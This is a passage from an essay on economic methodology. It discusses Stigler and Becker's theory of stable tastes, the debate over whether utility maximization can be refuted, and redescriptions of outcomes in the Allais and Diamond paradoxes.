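When e, the elasticity of demand, is 0.5, the user doesn't want to give up much euphoria even though its price has doubled. Since each dose now produces half as much euphoria, heroin use rises while euphoria falls. When e is 2, the user gives up most of the euphoria and needs only half as much heroin as before. For music the pattern is reversed, and listening time grows only if demand is elastic (e greater than 1).

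Stigler and Becker concluded that heroin use grows with exposure because the demand for euphoria is inelastic, and that people usually reverse the causation by saying that addiction makes the demand inelastic. From this they drew a test for cases where people use more and more of something for unclear reasons. An economist can estimate how use responds to price, and a low elasticity suggests a harmful addiction while a high one suggests a beneficial one. In the simple model, with S unchanged, a 10% price rise reduces use by about 5% when e is 0.5 and by about 17% when e is 2. A tax on a harmfully addictive good would therefore mainly take money from addicts, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one would mainly reduce consumption.

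By itself, this test sorts addictions into two groups but can't refute the model, which allows either result. It can refute the model if someone measures S separately. For example, doctors can check whether a given dose affects a regular user less than it once did. If it does, and use keeps growing even though demand is elastic, the simple model is wrong.

In the full model, the price of euphoria includes the damage to future euphoria, so A_j is added to the price instead of subtracted. Some people never try heroin because they foresee this damage. Stigler and Becker argued that those who foresee it accurately and use heroin anyway are better off than they would be if someone stopped them. By "harmful" they meant only that consumption reduces the stock, not that addiction is unwise or hurts other people. Becker and Kevin Murphy turned this reasoning into a full theory of rational addiction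 in 1988.

### Habit, advertising and fashion

For habit, the new stock is knowledge of one's surroundings and skill in dealing with them. Searching for the best price takes effort, so it can pay to keep going back to the same shop. If each search costs C, the item costs p, and the price a customer pays creeps up by a fraction δ with each purchase after a search, then the best number of purchases between searches is approximately

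r = √(2C/δp).

With a $5 search cost, a $10 item and a 1% creep, the customer should search once every ten purchases. If searching costs $20, she should search once every twenty. Stigler and Becker predicted that people would respond little to temporary changes, and that the young would respond more than the old to permanent ones, because older people have fewer years to benefit from learning new ways. The usual explanation, that the young are more easily seduced by novelty, also predicts this difference between young and old. One could test between the two explanations by looking at new habits that take hardly any time to learn. If Stigler and Becker were right, the old should take these up as readily as the young.

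Stigler and Becker explained advertising in terms of knowledge and a commodity such as prestige. John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertising creates new wants. They replied that it lowers the shadow price of something people already wanted. If an advertisement convinces buyers that a necklace brings 25% more prestige, the price of prestige from that necklace falls by 20%. If many other goods also supply prestige at a fixed price, the jeweler can now charge 25% more. They predicted that firms may have more reason to advertise when the market for the commodity is more competitive, because selling extra prestige then does less to lower its price. This prediction depends on their stated assumption that competition does not make it harder for a firm to set its product apart.

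This account of advertising is difficult to test, though, because nobody can observe the market for prestige. The economist has to decide which goods belong to it, and Stigler and Becker suggested that jewelry competes with large cars, furs, parties and respected occupations. They also allowed consumers' knowledge to be "real or fancied", so the account lacks the restriction on beliefs that Stigler used seven years later to answer the charge of tautology. Buyers who wrongly believe that a necklace brings them prestige may make exactly the same purchases as people who have acquired a taste for it.

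Stigler and Becker treated fashion as a way to produce social distinction. A person's distinction is the sum of what her social environment gives her and what she contributes herself. Suppose she has 100 units, 80 of them from her environment, and a pay rise makes her want 110. She then has to raise her own contribution from 20 to 30, or by 50%. This is why, they argued, fashion is a luxury even if the demand for distinction rises only in line with income. If other people also become richer and their efforts reduce what she gets from her environment to 70, she has to contribute 40. Stigler and Becker therefore expected more attention to fashion in rich countries than in poor ones. They also expected fashion to be concentrated in visible goods that don't last long, with more of it in furniture than in housing and none in automobile pistons. These predictions limit where fashion can appear,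 but the theory can't be used to predict which clothes will be fashionable next year.

### A change of skill or a change of taste

Suppose a music lover's utility is 2√M + Z, where Z is the money she has left for other things. Her demand for appreciation then has an elasticity of 2. Since M equals St, we can also write her utility as

2√S × √t + Z.

If her wage is w, she listens for S/w² hours a week. At $20 an hour and with S equal to 4,000, she listens for 10 hours, and if S doubles, she listens for 20. Stigler and Becker would say her skill has doubled and her tastes are the same. Another economist could say she likes music more, because the weight on √t has risen by 41%. Both would predict the same number of hours at every wage.

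The same is true of any utility function of the form U(St, Z). When S changes, the person's ranking of combinations of listening time and other things generally changes too, and we can call this a change in skill or in taste. Stigler and Becker recognized part of this when they noted that one could restate their analysis by saying that music capital raises the marginal utility of time spent on music.

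Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, quotes Tyler Cowen's 1989 objection that it is somewhat arbitrary to say a person's tastes have changed, but that a change in the household's production function "may be just as arbitrary". It makes little difference whether listening to music changes the taste for music or the ability of music to produce relaxation. For example, *Reflections on the Cultivation of Taste* uses the language of cultivated taste and arrives at the same condition as Stigler and Becker, that consumption grows if the underlying demand for what people perceive in the good is elastic.

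Stigler and Becker answered that changing tastes give the theorist "endless degrees of freedom", while explanations based on changes in prices and incomes have to obey the law of demand, under which people buy less of something when its price rises. To see how much this rules out, suppose the music lover listens for 10 hours a week in the first year, 25 in the second and 5 in the third, and her wage stays at $20. Skill levels of 4,000, 10,000 and 2,000 fit these hours exactly. The price of appreciation falls in the second year and rises in the third, while the amount she consumes rises and then falls. This obeys the law of demand, but nobody has observed either the price or the quantity, and we could have found skill levels to fit any other hours.

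The law does restrict her listening time while her skill stays the same. If her wage doubles, she should listen for a quarter as long. But it puts the same restriction on someone whose utility function over listening time is fixed for the moment, so explaining her behavior by prices has no advantage here over explaining it by tastes.

The function h, which ties skill to past consumption, can restrict the pattern over time. If more music always makes her more skilled, and nothing else affects her skill, then her skill can't drop from 10,000 to 2,000 after a year of heavy listening. Her hours would refute both that model and one in which her taste for music always grows with past listening. Jacobs reports a formal version of the point by Spinnewyn, who showed in 1981 that Stigler and Becker's approach is equivalent to a model of rational habit formation, in which people foresee how today's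 consumption will affect their later satisfaction.

Jacobs calls the approach "practically irrefutable" in its pure form and quotes Joel Sobel's complaint that the modeler may freely choose the levels of human capital, the production functions and the commodities. This criticism is fair when all three are left open, but too harsh when an economist commits to a rule for how skill grows and a range for the elasticity before looking at the data. Calling the stock a skill may also help by suggesting ways to measure it that don't rely on consumption, such as testing whether listeners can recognize a theme when it returns in another key.

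The difficulty also affects economists who believe that tastes change. In *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes*, Donaldson and Selden (1981) studied people who divide their wealth between several periods and whose tastes change along the way. For example, a person with $900 might plan to spend $300 in each of three years. After the first year, she decides to spend twice as much in the second year as in the third, so she spends $400 and then $200. An observer could suppose that she had wanted to spend $300, $400 and $200 from the start. Donaldson and Selden proved that, for a class of preferences that includes hers, a single unchanging utility function produces the same demand at all prices and levels of wealth. They concluded that economists can neither confirm nor refute a change of taste from demand alone unless they substantially restrict which preferences are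 possible. Asking her in the first year about her plans would reveal the change, but many economists accept only choices as evidence.

### When the price depends on the taste

Even if we could measure shadow prices, they might depend on tastes. Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter had raised this problem in 1975, in a critique of household production theory. They pointed out that housework often involves joint production, meaning that an hour of it produces two things at once. A person who cooks gets a meal and also an hour of cooking, which may be pleasant or tedious.

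A home-cooked dinner that takes $8 of ingredients and an hour of a $20-an-hour cook's time has a shadow price of $28 only if the cook is indifferent between cooking and working. If he would pay $5 to cook rather than work, the price is $23, and if he would pay $5 to avoid cooking, it is $33. Three people with the same wage, ingredients and skill therefore face three different prices because they feel differently about cooking. An economist who uses these prices to explain their dinners is explaining them partly by taste.

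The music example has the same problem. Stigler and Becker remarked in a footnote that addiction is in some ways a special case of joint production, since an hour of music produces both appreciation and skill. The value of the skill depends on how much music the person expects to hear. In the simple version, where M equals St, a 1% gain in skill saves six minutes a week for someone who plans to listen for ten hours, and 36 seconds for someone who plans to listen for one. The person who likes music more may therefore face a lower price for it. This undermines the claim that prices can replace tastes in the explanation, though it doesn't make the model useless. Economists have made little use of commodity shadow prices in empirical work.

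### Alcohol and Mozart

Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes are the same for everyone is bolder than the claim that they are stable. In Mises Daily's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Gene Callahan, writing from the viewpoint of the Austrian school of economics, asks why heroin users with the same tastes as music lovers would keep pursuing less and less euphoria when they could spend the time on music, which would reward them more and more. He also asks where the inelastic demand for euphoria comes from, if not from a strong taste for it, and why most people who use heroin do not have that demand.

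Stigler and Becker could point to differences in skill and education. They suggested that schooling makes time spent on music more productive, which would explain why educated people listen to more "good" music, by which they meant music that educated people like. But if two brothers have the same schooling and income, and one becomes an alcoholic while the other spends his evenings at concerts, an economist who assumes identical tastes has to find some other difference between them. If there is no evidence of one, the economist can always suppose that the brothers were born with different stocks of capital. Stigler and Becker admitted that they did not know why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, and said they would welcome an explanation from any behavioral discipline. This position was more modest than their complaint about economists who hand problems over to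 psychologists.

Stigler and Becker argued that the assumption of stable preferences, applied consistently, rules out time preference, the tendency to care less about a pleasure simply because it lies in the future. They knew of no significant behavior that time preference had helped to explain. Even so, they allowed for a discount rate in the utility function of their music lover. They called work on attitudes to risk "one of the richest sources of ad hoc assumptions concerning tastes". Becker had made such an assumption himself in 1968, when he inferred from crime statistics that offenders enjoy risk.

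Philosophers have tried to work out which changes in preference a theory of fixed tastes can explain. It can easily explain why a woman stops wanting to eat a berry when she learns that it is poisonous, because she wants to stay alive as much as before. Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, examines the claim that maximizing expected utility under fixed and universal tastes provides a general framework for explaining behavior. His simplest model attributes every change in preference to new information, as with the berry. His second model also lets prior beliefs change, so the woman might come to think that wild plants in general are more dangerous. In the third, which Bradley calls generalized conditioning, her fundamental desires can change too, and she might stop liking sour fruit.

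Franz Dietrich and Christian List's *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011) concerns preference changes that come from experience or psychology rather than from learning a fact. In the model, only some of an option's features matter to a person at a given time, and her preferences can change when different features begin to matter. Someone who loses interest in parties after a bereavement may not have learned anything about parties, but an economist could still treat her tastes as fixed by saying that her capital for producing enjoyment at parties has fallen. Bradley replies that the assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed may be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace, and no better constrained by evidence.

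This doesn't show that changing tastes explain more. A model that allows information, beliefs and desires all to change can fit anything a model with fixed desires can, and usually more. The dispute was still going on in December 2025, when the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff reviewed a book by the economist David Kreps in *David M. Kreps, Arguing About Tastes*. Kreps urges economists to model changes in what motivates people, and rejects Becker's approach because it relies too heavily on variables that nobody can observe. Grüne-Yanoff answers that Kreps faces a similar problem, because if beliefs and desires can both change, infinitely many combinations of them are compatible with any choice a person makes.

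## The charge that the theory rules nothing out, and the replies, from 1976

Becker admitted in 1976 that unseen costs complete his theory in an "almost tautological" way. His critics have made stronger charges, often without distinguishing them. One is that "people maximize utility" is true by definition. Another is that it is a claim about the world, quite possibly a false one, that no observation could refute. A third is that economists patch particular models each time the evidence goes against them. These charges can't all apply to the same statement. For example, a definition can't be false, and a model that already fits everything doesn't need patching.

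### Egoists by definition

Suppose a woman gives $50 to a campaign against torture. An economist infers from the gift that she prefers giving the money to keeping it. He assigns giving a higher number than keeping and calls the number her utility. If he then says that she gave the money because doing so maximized her utility, he has only described the gift again. And if he takes utility to mean her own welfare, he makes her an egoist whether she gives the money away or spends it on shoes.

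The economist Amartya Sen attacked this way of thinking in *Rational Fools* (1977), disputing that people pursue their self-interest in every act. He wrote that none of his criticisms depended on a definition of rationality. In an example of his that Ostapiuk retells, a person who feels ill on hearing of torture, and is worse off for it, is moved by sympathy. Sen used the word "commitment" for the case of someone who is no worse off but still thinks that torture is wrong and that somebody should stop it.

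Sympathy fits fairly easily into a broadened utility function, because the sympathetic person feels better when the torture stops. Commitment is harder to fit and can lead to different behavior. Suppose the woman could pay $10 for a news service that leaves out every report of torture. She might buy it and keep the other $40 if she gave out of sympathy, but it would be useless to her if she gave out of commitment.

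Becker's work on the family contains a similar pair, which Ostapiuk also discusses. A selfish wife lets her husband read in bed, although it disturbs her sleep, because she expects him to more than make up for it. A loving wife also lets him read. Becker wanted to show that the two behave alike, but they do so only while the husband keeps compensating the selfish wife, who would otherwise have no reason to let him read.

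Becker could fairly answer that he had never equated utility with selfishness. In a passage that Ostapiuk quotes, he allowed that people may be "selfish, altruistic, loyal, spiteful, or masochistic" and still maximize welfare as they conceive it. This answers the charge that the theory assumes egoism, but not the charge that it rules nothing out, because the more broadly welfare is defined, the easier it is to explain any choice after the fact as maximizing it.

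The economic theorists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended the definition itself in their 2008 essay "The Case for Mindless Economics". In their view, saying that someone maximizes utility just describes how she chooses, and Ostapiuk cites them as holding that the tautology is a strength. An economist observes what people buy, estimates a utility function from it and uses the function to predict what they will buy at other prices. This requires no theory of the mind, so evidence from psychology or brain scans can't refute it.

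This is a good defence of a modest kind of economics. If a household has spent a fifth of its income on food at several different prices, an economist can summarize the pattern in a utility function and predict that the household will spend a fifth next year. But the prediction assumes that the household's preferences are stable, meaning that its utility function will be the same next year. That assumption isn't true by definition and could be wrong.

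Stigler answered the charge of tautology by assuming that people are right on average about the consequences of their actions. He added that a theory is not a tautology if it can be wrong, and joked that economists had more than enough theories they knew to be inadequate. The argument is weak because those were particular theories, and their failure did not make economists give up maximization.

Sen's criticism is strongest against economists who want to draw conclusions about welfare. He asked whether a single ranking could represent all of a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. A person who had no use for these distinctions, he wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". Sen wanted to replace the single ranking with a structure that included metarankings, which rank preferences themselves. A smoker, for instance, might rank a non-smoker's preferences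 above her own. Economists who follow Gul and Pesendorfer can predict that she will buy cigarettes, but they need another argument to conclude that the cigarettes are good for her.

### Something that everyone maximizes

Lawrence Boland, an economist who specialized in methodology, argued in 1981 that critics cannot refute the claim that "people maximize utility", even if it is more than a definition. He restated the argument in his book *Principles of economics* (Boland, 2013), where he gives the hypothesis as "For all decision-makers there is something they maximize."

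One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. One sighting would prove the claim that there is a black swan somewhere, but no search could refute it, because the swan might always be somewhere else. Boland's sentence combines the two forms. The word "all" makes it impossible to prove, and "something" makes it impossible to refute. If a critic produces a consumer who seems to maximize nothing, an economist can ask how the critic knows that the consumer isn't maximizing something else.

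Boland did not think this made the hypothesis a tautology, because it could be false even if nobody could show it. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, agrees, and complains that several important authors, including Herbert Simon, confused tautologies with claims that cannot be refuted. In an earlier version of the same paper, Hodgson (2003) reports that many readers took Boland's article for a defence of mainstream economics, but Boland was not praising the hypothesis. He advised critics to look instead at what maximization requires, such as Alfred Marshall's condition that people have a sufficiently free range of choice.

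Boland had less patience with the argument, associated with the economist George Shackle, that nobody can maximize because nobody has the necessary knowledge. He replied that consumers don't need true knowledge and only have to think they have found the best option. This is a reasonable answer to Shackle, but it gives up the restriction Stigler had relied on. If people don't have to be right about the consequences of their actions, an economist can also treat the buyer of a useless medicine as a maximizer.

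Bruce Caldwell's 1983 reply to Boland, one of two early replies, accepted his conclusion but gave a different reason for it. According to Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik's *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis* (1999), Caldwell thought the problem was that the hypothesis does not specify what people maximize. He compared it to saying that they maximize "glitch" when nobody knows what glitch is. He also thought that if a shopper failed the revealed-preference test, economists could always say that her preferences or information had changed between purchases.

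Philippe Mongin, a philosopher and economist, thought that Boland had got the logic wrong. In *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?* (1986), he considers the claim that for every consumer there is a utility function that represents his preferences. This has the form that Boland thought irrefutable. But if a consumer strictly prefers apples to bananas, finds bananas at least as good as cherries, and finds cherries at least as good as apples, no utility function fits. The cycle rules out all utility functions together, so the critic doesn't have to reject infinitely many of them one by one. In the same way, we can show that no whole number lies between three and four without checking every whole number.

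Dasgupta and colleagues give a sillier counterexample, the claim that everyone who grew up outside a clinic breathed in, in their first year, some pollutant that makes people completely bald by twenty-five. This claim too is about all people and some unspecified thing, and anyone over twenty-five who grew up outside a clinic and has hair refutes it. They also reject Caldwell's explanation. A person who maximizes glitch must still choose consistently, so economists can test whether she maximizes something without knowing what it is.

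### One function for all choices

Mongin borrows an example from Simon that helps to explain why Boland's argument seemed convincing. Suppose someone has measured two quantities, x and y, several times, and i is the number of the measurement. Compare these claims:

There is a k such that, for every i, y_i = k x_i.

For every i, there is a k such that y_i = k x_i.

If x and y are 1 and 2 the first time, and 2 and 5 the second, the upper claim is false, since k would have to be both 2 and 2.5. The lower claim is true of these measurements and any others in which x isn't zero, because it allows a new k each time. Mongin remarks that the lower claim would be a rather absurd scientific theory.

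Utility functions can take the place of k. The claim that one utility function fits all of a person's choices can be false, and the fruit shopper who bought pears on Monday and apples on Tuesday refutes it, provided that she prefers more fruit to less. The claim that for each choice there is some utility function that fits it can't be false, because a trivial rationalization is always available. Boland's phrase "there is something they maximize" can be read either way. Mongin reads it as the first claim, which is how textbooks present the theory. A critic who says that the theory fits anything is usually thinking of an economist who adopts a new function whenever he needs one.

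This is the best argument for Becker's insistence on stable preferences. Some assumption of this kind turns the lower claim into the upper one, though he and Stigler are often mocked for supposing that tastes never change. The assumption needn't be as strong as theirs. An economist could let tastes change according to a rule, as long as the same rule has to fit every observation.

Dasgupta and colleagues reject the arguments of Boland and Caldwell but agree with their conclusion. To find a cycle, an observer must first decide which options are the same. They imagine a man who chooses beef stew over rice salad on cold days and salad over stew on hot days. An observer who doesn't know about the weather will think the man contradicts himself, but one who counts stew on a cold day and stew on a hot day as different options will see no contradiction. Outside a fully controlled experiment, infinitely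 many features might matter to the man. An apparent contradiction therefore shows only that either he isn't a maximizer or the observer has described his options wrongly.

Economists don't expect choices to be consistent in every setting. In one game theory example from Dasgupta and colleagues, a player chooses action a when a, b and c are available, but switches to c when b is removed. This looks as odd as a diner switching from chicken to beef on learning that the fish is off. But while b is available, c is never better for her than b, so her opponent assumes that she won't play c, and his best response makes a her best move. Once b is gone, he can no longer rule out c, and the response he then prefers makes c her best move. She cares about the outcome, which depends on her opponent's action as well as her own, and she gets the best outcome she can both times.

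So part of Boland's conclusion survives, for a reason that has little to do with the words "all" and "some". As Dasgupta and colleagues note, every science shares this problem, because no scientist can test a hypothesis in isolation. A chemist who gets an unexpected result can suspect a dirty flask, but she can also wash it and try again, and she will lose credibility if she blames the flask every time. An economist who blames the description of the options should have to run a similar check, for example by predicting that the man will order salad in an overheated restaurant in January.

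### From bacteria to bears

Hodgson accepts that utility maximization is irrefutable and thinks economists are wrong to be pleased about how much it covers. He distinguishes it from payoff maximization, the claim that people maximize an explicit reward, such as the money offered in an experiment. Given a choice between $10 for certain and a 2% chance of $1,000, some people take the $10, although the gamble is worth $20 on average. They are not maximizing their expected payoff, but they may be maximizing utility, because an economist can always assume that they dislike risk. In Hodgson's view, experiments have shown payoff maximization to be false but cannot refute utility maximization, because it rules out no behavior.

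Hodgson's argument is too quick about risk. Suppose the economist proposes that utility is the square root of the money won. The sure $10 then has a utility of about 3.16 and the gamble has an expected utility of only 0.63, so the function fits the person's choice of the $10. But the same function implies that she would prefer even a sure 50 cents to the gamble. If she turns down a sure $1 for the gamble, the function is wrong. Hodgson is right that some other function will fit both choices. But this shows only that economists can keep revising their account of risk, not whether they learn anything when they do.

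Hodgson also argues that inconsistent choices can never refute fixed preferences. If utility depends on both what a person consumes and her surroundings, an economist can always attribute the inconsistency to the surroundings, because some part of them will have changed between the two choices, however slightly. But if that made a theory empty, every theory would be empty, since no two physics experiments take place in exactly the same surroundings either.

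Hodgson's better objection is that a theory broad enough to cover other organisms can't tell us much about human beings in particular, with their cultures and institutions. The economist Gordon Tullock claimed that organisms from bacteria to bears can be treated as if they had the kind of utility function found in textbooks. But if an economist says that a chicken crossed the road to maximize its utility, we learn nothing about chickens or roads. We could also say that we are all pawns of God, or that aliens have programmed us. These theories are perfectly general, and Hodgson thinks they explain nothing because they do not identify a causal mechanism.

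It is a mistake to treat a theory that applies to everything as if it were compatible with any outcome. Newton's law of gravitation applies to both apples and moons but rules out almost every path that either might take, whereas the theory about aliens rules out nothing. Generality is a fault only when a theory rules out nothing, and the range from bacteria to bears doesn't by itself show whether utility maximization has that fault. Hodgson mentions experiments in which rats had downward-sloping demand curves. This was a real finding, because the rats might have behaved otherwise. But it is weak evidence that rats maximize, because Becker himself had shown in 1962 that shoppers who choose at random also have downward-sloping demand.

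Milton Friedman, whose methodology influenced Becker, would have rejected the demand for a mechanism. He argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. Boland called this view instrumentalism. According to Hirsch and De Marchi's *Methodology*, he meant that theories are convenient ways of generating true predictions. Friedman's argument responds to the objection that shoppers don't actually calculate marginal utilities, but it doesn't answer the charge that the theory fits everything. Friedman wanted predictions that were not truisms and that concerned phenomena nobody had yet observed. By that standard, choosing a utility function that fits last year's behavior does not count in an economist's favor.

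Hodgson accepts that a science can include principles that cannot be refuted. Scientists rely on the principle that every event has a cause, for example, though no observation could overturn it. Maximization might play a similar role in economics. But Hodgson follows the historian of economics Mark Blaug in pointing out that maximization yields interesting predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions about what people value or what constrains them, so those assumptions deserve most of the credit when a prediction succeeds.

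### The pleasure of voting

Early rational-choice models of elections had trouble explaining why people vote. Suppose a voter has one chance in ten million of deciding an election, and it would be worth $10,000 to her if her side won. The expected benefit of her vote is a tenth of a cent. If going to the polling station costs her $5 in time and trouble, she should stay at home, and so should nearly everyone else. As Hodgson recounts in the 2003 version of his paper, some models predicted that nobody would turn out. Political theorists then supposed that people get satisfaction from the act of voting. A theorist could now explain her voting by putting that satisfaction at $6, or her staying at home by putting it at $4.

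Blaug accused Becker of "adhockery". According to Ostapiuk, he thought Becker used a cumbersome apparatus to reach sometimes obvious conclusions, and kept adding assumptions until the approach was "compatible with almost any finding". Blaug also complained that economists in general preach falsification but play "tennis with the net down". In his view, they look for cases that fit their predictions and seldom for cases that might contradict them.

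The political scientists Donald Green and Ian Shapiro made a similar argument against their own field in *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), with voter turnout as one of their main examples. They argued that rational-choice theorists too often built models to fit facts they already knew and neglected to compare them with rival explanations. When a model failed, its defenders might decide that the theory had never applied to that kind of case. Unlike Boland's argument, this is a criticism of how people do research, so better research could answer it.

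Defenders can reply that scientists are always patching their theories, often rightly. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed there was another planet. They worked out where it should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. Economists also have reason to prefer a patch to a new theory that may not explain what the old one did. Armen Alchian warned in 1965, in a passage quoted in Boland's *The Foundations of Economic Method*, against sweeping economic theory aside in favor of "new ad hoc theories" that explain only or mainly what the old one could not. He wanted a more general theory that would keep the old successes. A critic who says that people vote out of habit, for example, still has to explain why they buy less petrol when the price goes up.

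If an unseen cost or benefit is judged, as Becker suggests, by whether it helps economists predict how people respond to changes, the satisfaction from voting has some use. If that satisfaction stays the same but the nearest polling station closes, raising the cost of her trip from $5 to $7, our voter should stay at home. The assumption also implies that a close race should hardly affect turnout, because even if her chance of deciding the election rises a hundredfold, the expected benefit is only ten cents. If turnout rises sharply in close races, the theorist would need another assumption, perhaps that voting is more satisfying when the race is exciting.

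Some of these additions to the utility function may be correct, since people probably do enjoy voting. The objection is that if the theorist chose the amount of satisfaction to match turnout, turnout can't be evidence that the satisfaction exists. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as what happens when a polling station closes.

### Ostapiuk's verdict

Ostapiuk uses Lakatos's scheme to turn these complaints into a judgment on Becker's whole programme. He puts utility maximization, instrumental rationality (pursuing one's goals efficiently, whatever they are) and equilibrium in the hard core. Becker had named stable preferences as part of the heart of his approach, but Ostapiuk, like Blaug, treats them as a negative heuristic, Lakatos's term for a rule about what researchers should not do. Here the rule forbids explaining behavior by postulating a new taste. This reading of Stigler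 and Becker seems sensible, since they were partly advising economists where to look.

Ostapiuk argues that Becker needed the rule of stable preferences to avoid tautology, because a change in taste can explain anything. In his view the attempt failed because preferences do change. For example, a person who sincerely plans to start saving next month may prefer to spend the money when the month comes. Without the rule, he argues, economists can explain choices only after people have made them.

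He uses education to show how the protective belt works. The theory of human capital implies that people study as long as the expected gains exceed the costs. If a student chooses a course that leads to badly paid work, economists can say she values other things besides money. If she misjudged her future wages, they can say she did her best with limited information. If whole professions have too many graduates, they can say the market is still adjusting. If economists were free to use all these replies whenever they liked, no pattern of enrolment could count against the theory.

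Ostapiuk concludes that the programme is degenerating. His evidence includes Becker's statements, findings from behavioral economics about impatience, and Blaug's opinion that the approach had produced few new facts. He also uses invented cases, such as a shipwrecked woman who drinks seawater although she knows it will harm her. He cites no statistical test of the addiction, family or crime models.

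That is a serious omission. Ostapiuk shows that maximization can survive any criticism, which means it belongs to the hard core, but this doesn't show that the programme is degenerating. He would also have to show that the changes in the protective belt led to no successful new predictions. On this point he relies mainly on Blaug, whose book appeared in 1992, before economists had carried out many of the relevant tests.

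His treatment of behavioral economics has the same gap. Ostapiuk argues that mainstream economists absorbed its findings by changing the shape of the utility function or the way people discount the future, and so left the core intact. But some of these changes led to new predictions. For example, if people give extra weight to the present and know it, some of them should pay to lock up their savings, while people who discount the future at a steady rate have no such reason to pay.

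Ostapiuk acknowledges that his choice of hard core is open for discussion. He also accepts that Lakatos's scheme can't be used to decide which of two programmes is better, because economists have so few experiments in which to look for new facts. He still finds it useful for showing how a programme is put together. These caveats are sensible, but they fit badly with his verdict that the programme is degenerating, because that verdict depends on its record of new facts.

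Whether Becker's programme deserves that verdict depends on the assumptions that he and his followers added to the hard core, such as consumption capital and the altruistic head of the family. Each assumption has to be tested to see whether it predicted anything that had not yet been observed, because neither Blaug's complaint nor Ostapiuk's argument settles this.

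## Redescribing outcomes to keep choices consistent, 1953 to 1993

A man who orders stew on cold days and salad on hot ones contradicts himself only if stew is the same option in any weather. Decision theorists, who study the conditions that a rational person's choices should satisfy, face the same problem when they describe outcomes, the things to which a utility function assigns numbers. They can describe an outcome coarsely, as "nothing", or finely, as "nothing, after turning down a fortune". From the 1950s, critics devised choices that seemed sensible but broke one of the theory's axioms, the basic conditions from which theorists prove that a utility function exists. Defenders often replied that the critics had left something out of their descriptions of the outcomes.

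### A hundred million francs for certain

The French economist Maurice Allais published the most famous case in 1953. In a common way of presenting it, someone draws one ball from an urn containing balls numbered 1 to 100, and each gamble pays the following amounts, in millions of francs.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 100 |
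| Second choice, safer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought that a very prudent person could take the safe option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. In the first, she can have a fortune for certain and may not want to risk it. In the second, she will probably get nothing whichever option she takes, so she may as well try for the larger prize.

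These choices violate the independence axiom. If a person prefers A to B, the axiom requires her to prefer a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise to one that gives B with the same probability and C otherwise. C should make no difference, because she gets it in the same circumstances either way. In Allais's case C is whatever balls 12 to 100 pay, which is 100 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. If we cancel it from both sides, the two choices imply

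First: 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0)
Second: 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100)

and no utility function satisfies both.

Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, shows that Allais meant the case to demonstrate that a sensible person could reject the axiom. Allais was writing about "the rational man", not the "real man", so a defender of the axiom can't just reply that people make mistakes. Many economists later used the case as evidence that people do not maximize expected utility.

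The defender can say instead that drawing ball 11 leads to different outcomes in the two choices. A person who takes the risky gamble in the first choice gets nothing and knows she gave up a certain fortune. If she takes the riskier gamble in the second, she also gets nothing, but she would probably have got nothing anyway. If we call the first outcome "nothing, with regret" and the second "nothing, without regret", u(0) no longer stands for the same thing in both lines, and the contradiction disappears.

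Suppose winning nothing is worth 0 to her, 100 million francs is worth 10 and 500 million is worth 12. She then takes the riskier gamble in the second choice, by 1.2 to 1.1. In the first choice, the risky gamble is worth 10.1 without regret, against 10 for the safe option. Regret has only a 1% chance of arising, so for her to choose the safe option it must lower her utility by more than 10 units, the value of 100 million francs. Her two choices are also consistent with valuing 500 million at 11.1, in which case regret would only have to lower her utility by more than 1 unit.

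The decision theorist Howard Raiffa described this reply in 1968 without endorsing it, and complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero". Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, add that its defenders have not thought regret through. Someone who takes the safe gamble and draws ball 5 may also regret missing 500 million. And if regret means comparing what she got with what the other gamble would have paid on the same ball, ball 11 should cause as much regret in the second choice as in the first. In both cases she gets nothing and could have had 100 million. The usual theories of regret use this comparison, so they satisfy the axiom but can't produce Allais's choices.

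Disappointment does better, because it depends on what the same gamble might have paid on other balls. The risky gamble in the first choice pays 139 million on average and the riskier one in the second pays 50 million, so getting nothing is more disappointing in the first. Baccelli and Mongin claim to get Allais's choices by judging each gamble by its worst case, but this is a slip, because that rule favors the safer gamble both times. In the second choice, the safer gamble pays 11 million on average, so getting nothing from it is less disappointing than getting nothing from the riskier one. We can get his choices by weighting the cases by their probabilities instead. If a prize that falls x million short of the average lowers utility by 0.02√x, then with the first set of numbers the safe gamble is better in the first choice, by 10 to 9.99, and the riskier one is better in the second, by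 1.07 to 1.04.

This theory could be proved wrong, because the same formula has to cover every other gamble she faces. The theory violates the independence axiom if outcomes are sums of money, but satisfies it if they include the disappointment. Baccelli and Mongin count this as a failure to save the axiom. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, replying to them, would rather keep the expected-utility rule and restrict the utility function. The choice seems to be mostly a matter of convenience, since the formula rules out the same behavior either way.

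### One toy and two children

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised a different problem for independence. In a version that later writers often use, a parent has one indivisible toy and two children, Ann and Ben, with equal claims to it. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright.

If outcomes record only who gets the toy, she violates the axiom. Since she is indifferent to whether Ann or Ben gets it, she should also be indifferent between tossing a coin for it and giving it to Ben. If each outcome is worth 10, the toss is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10, which is also 10.

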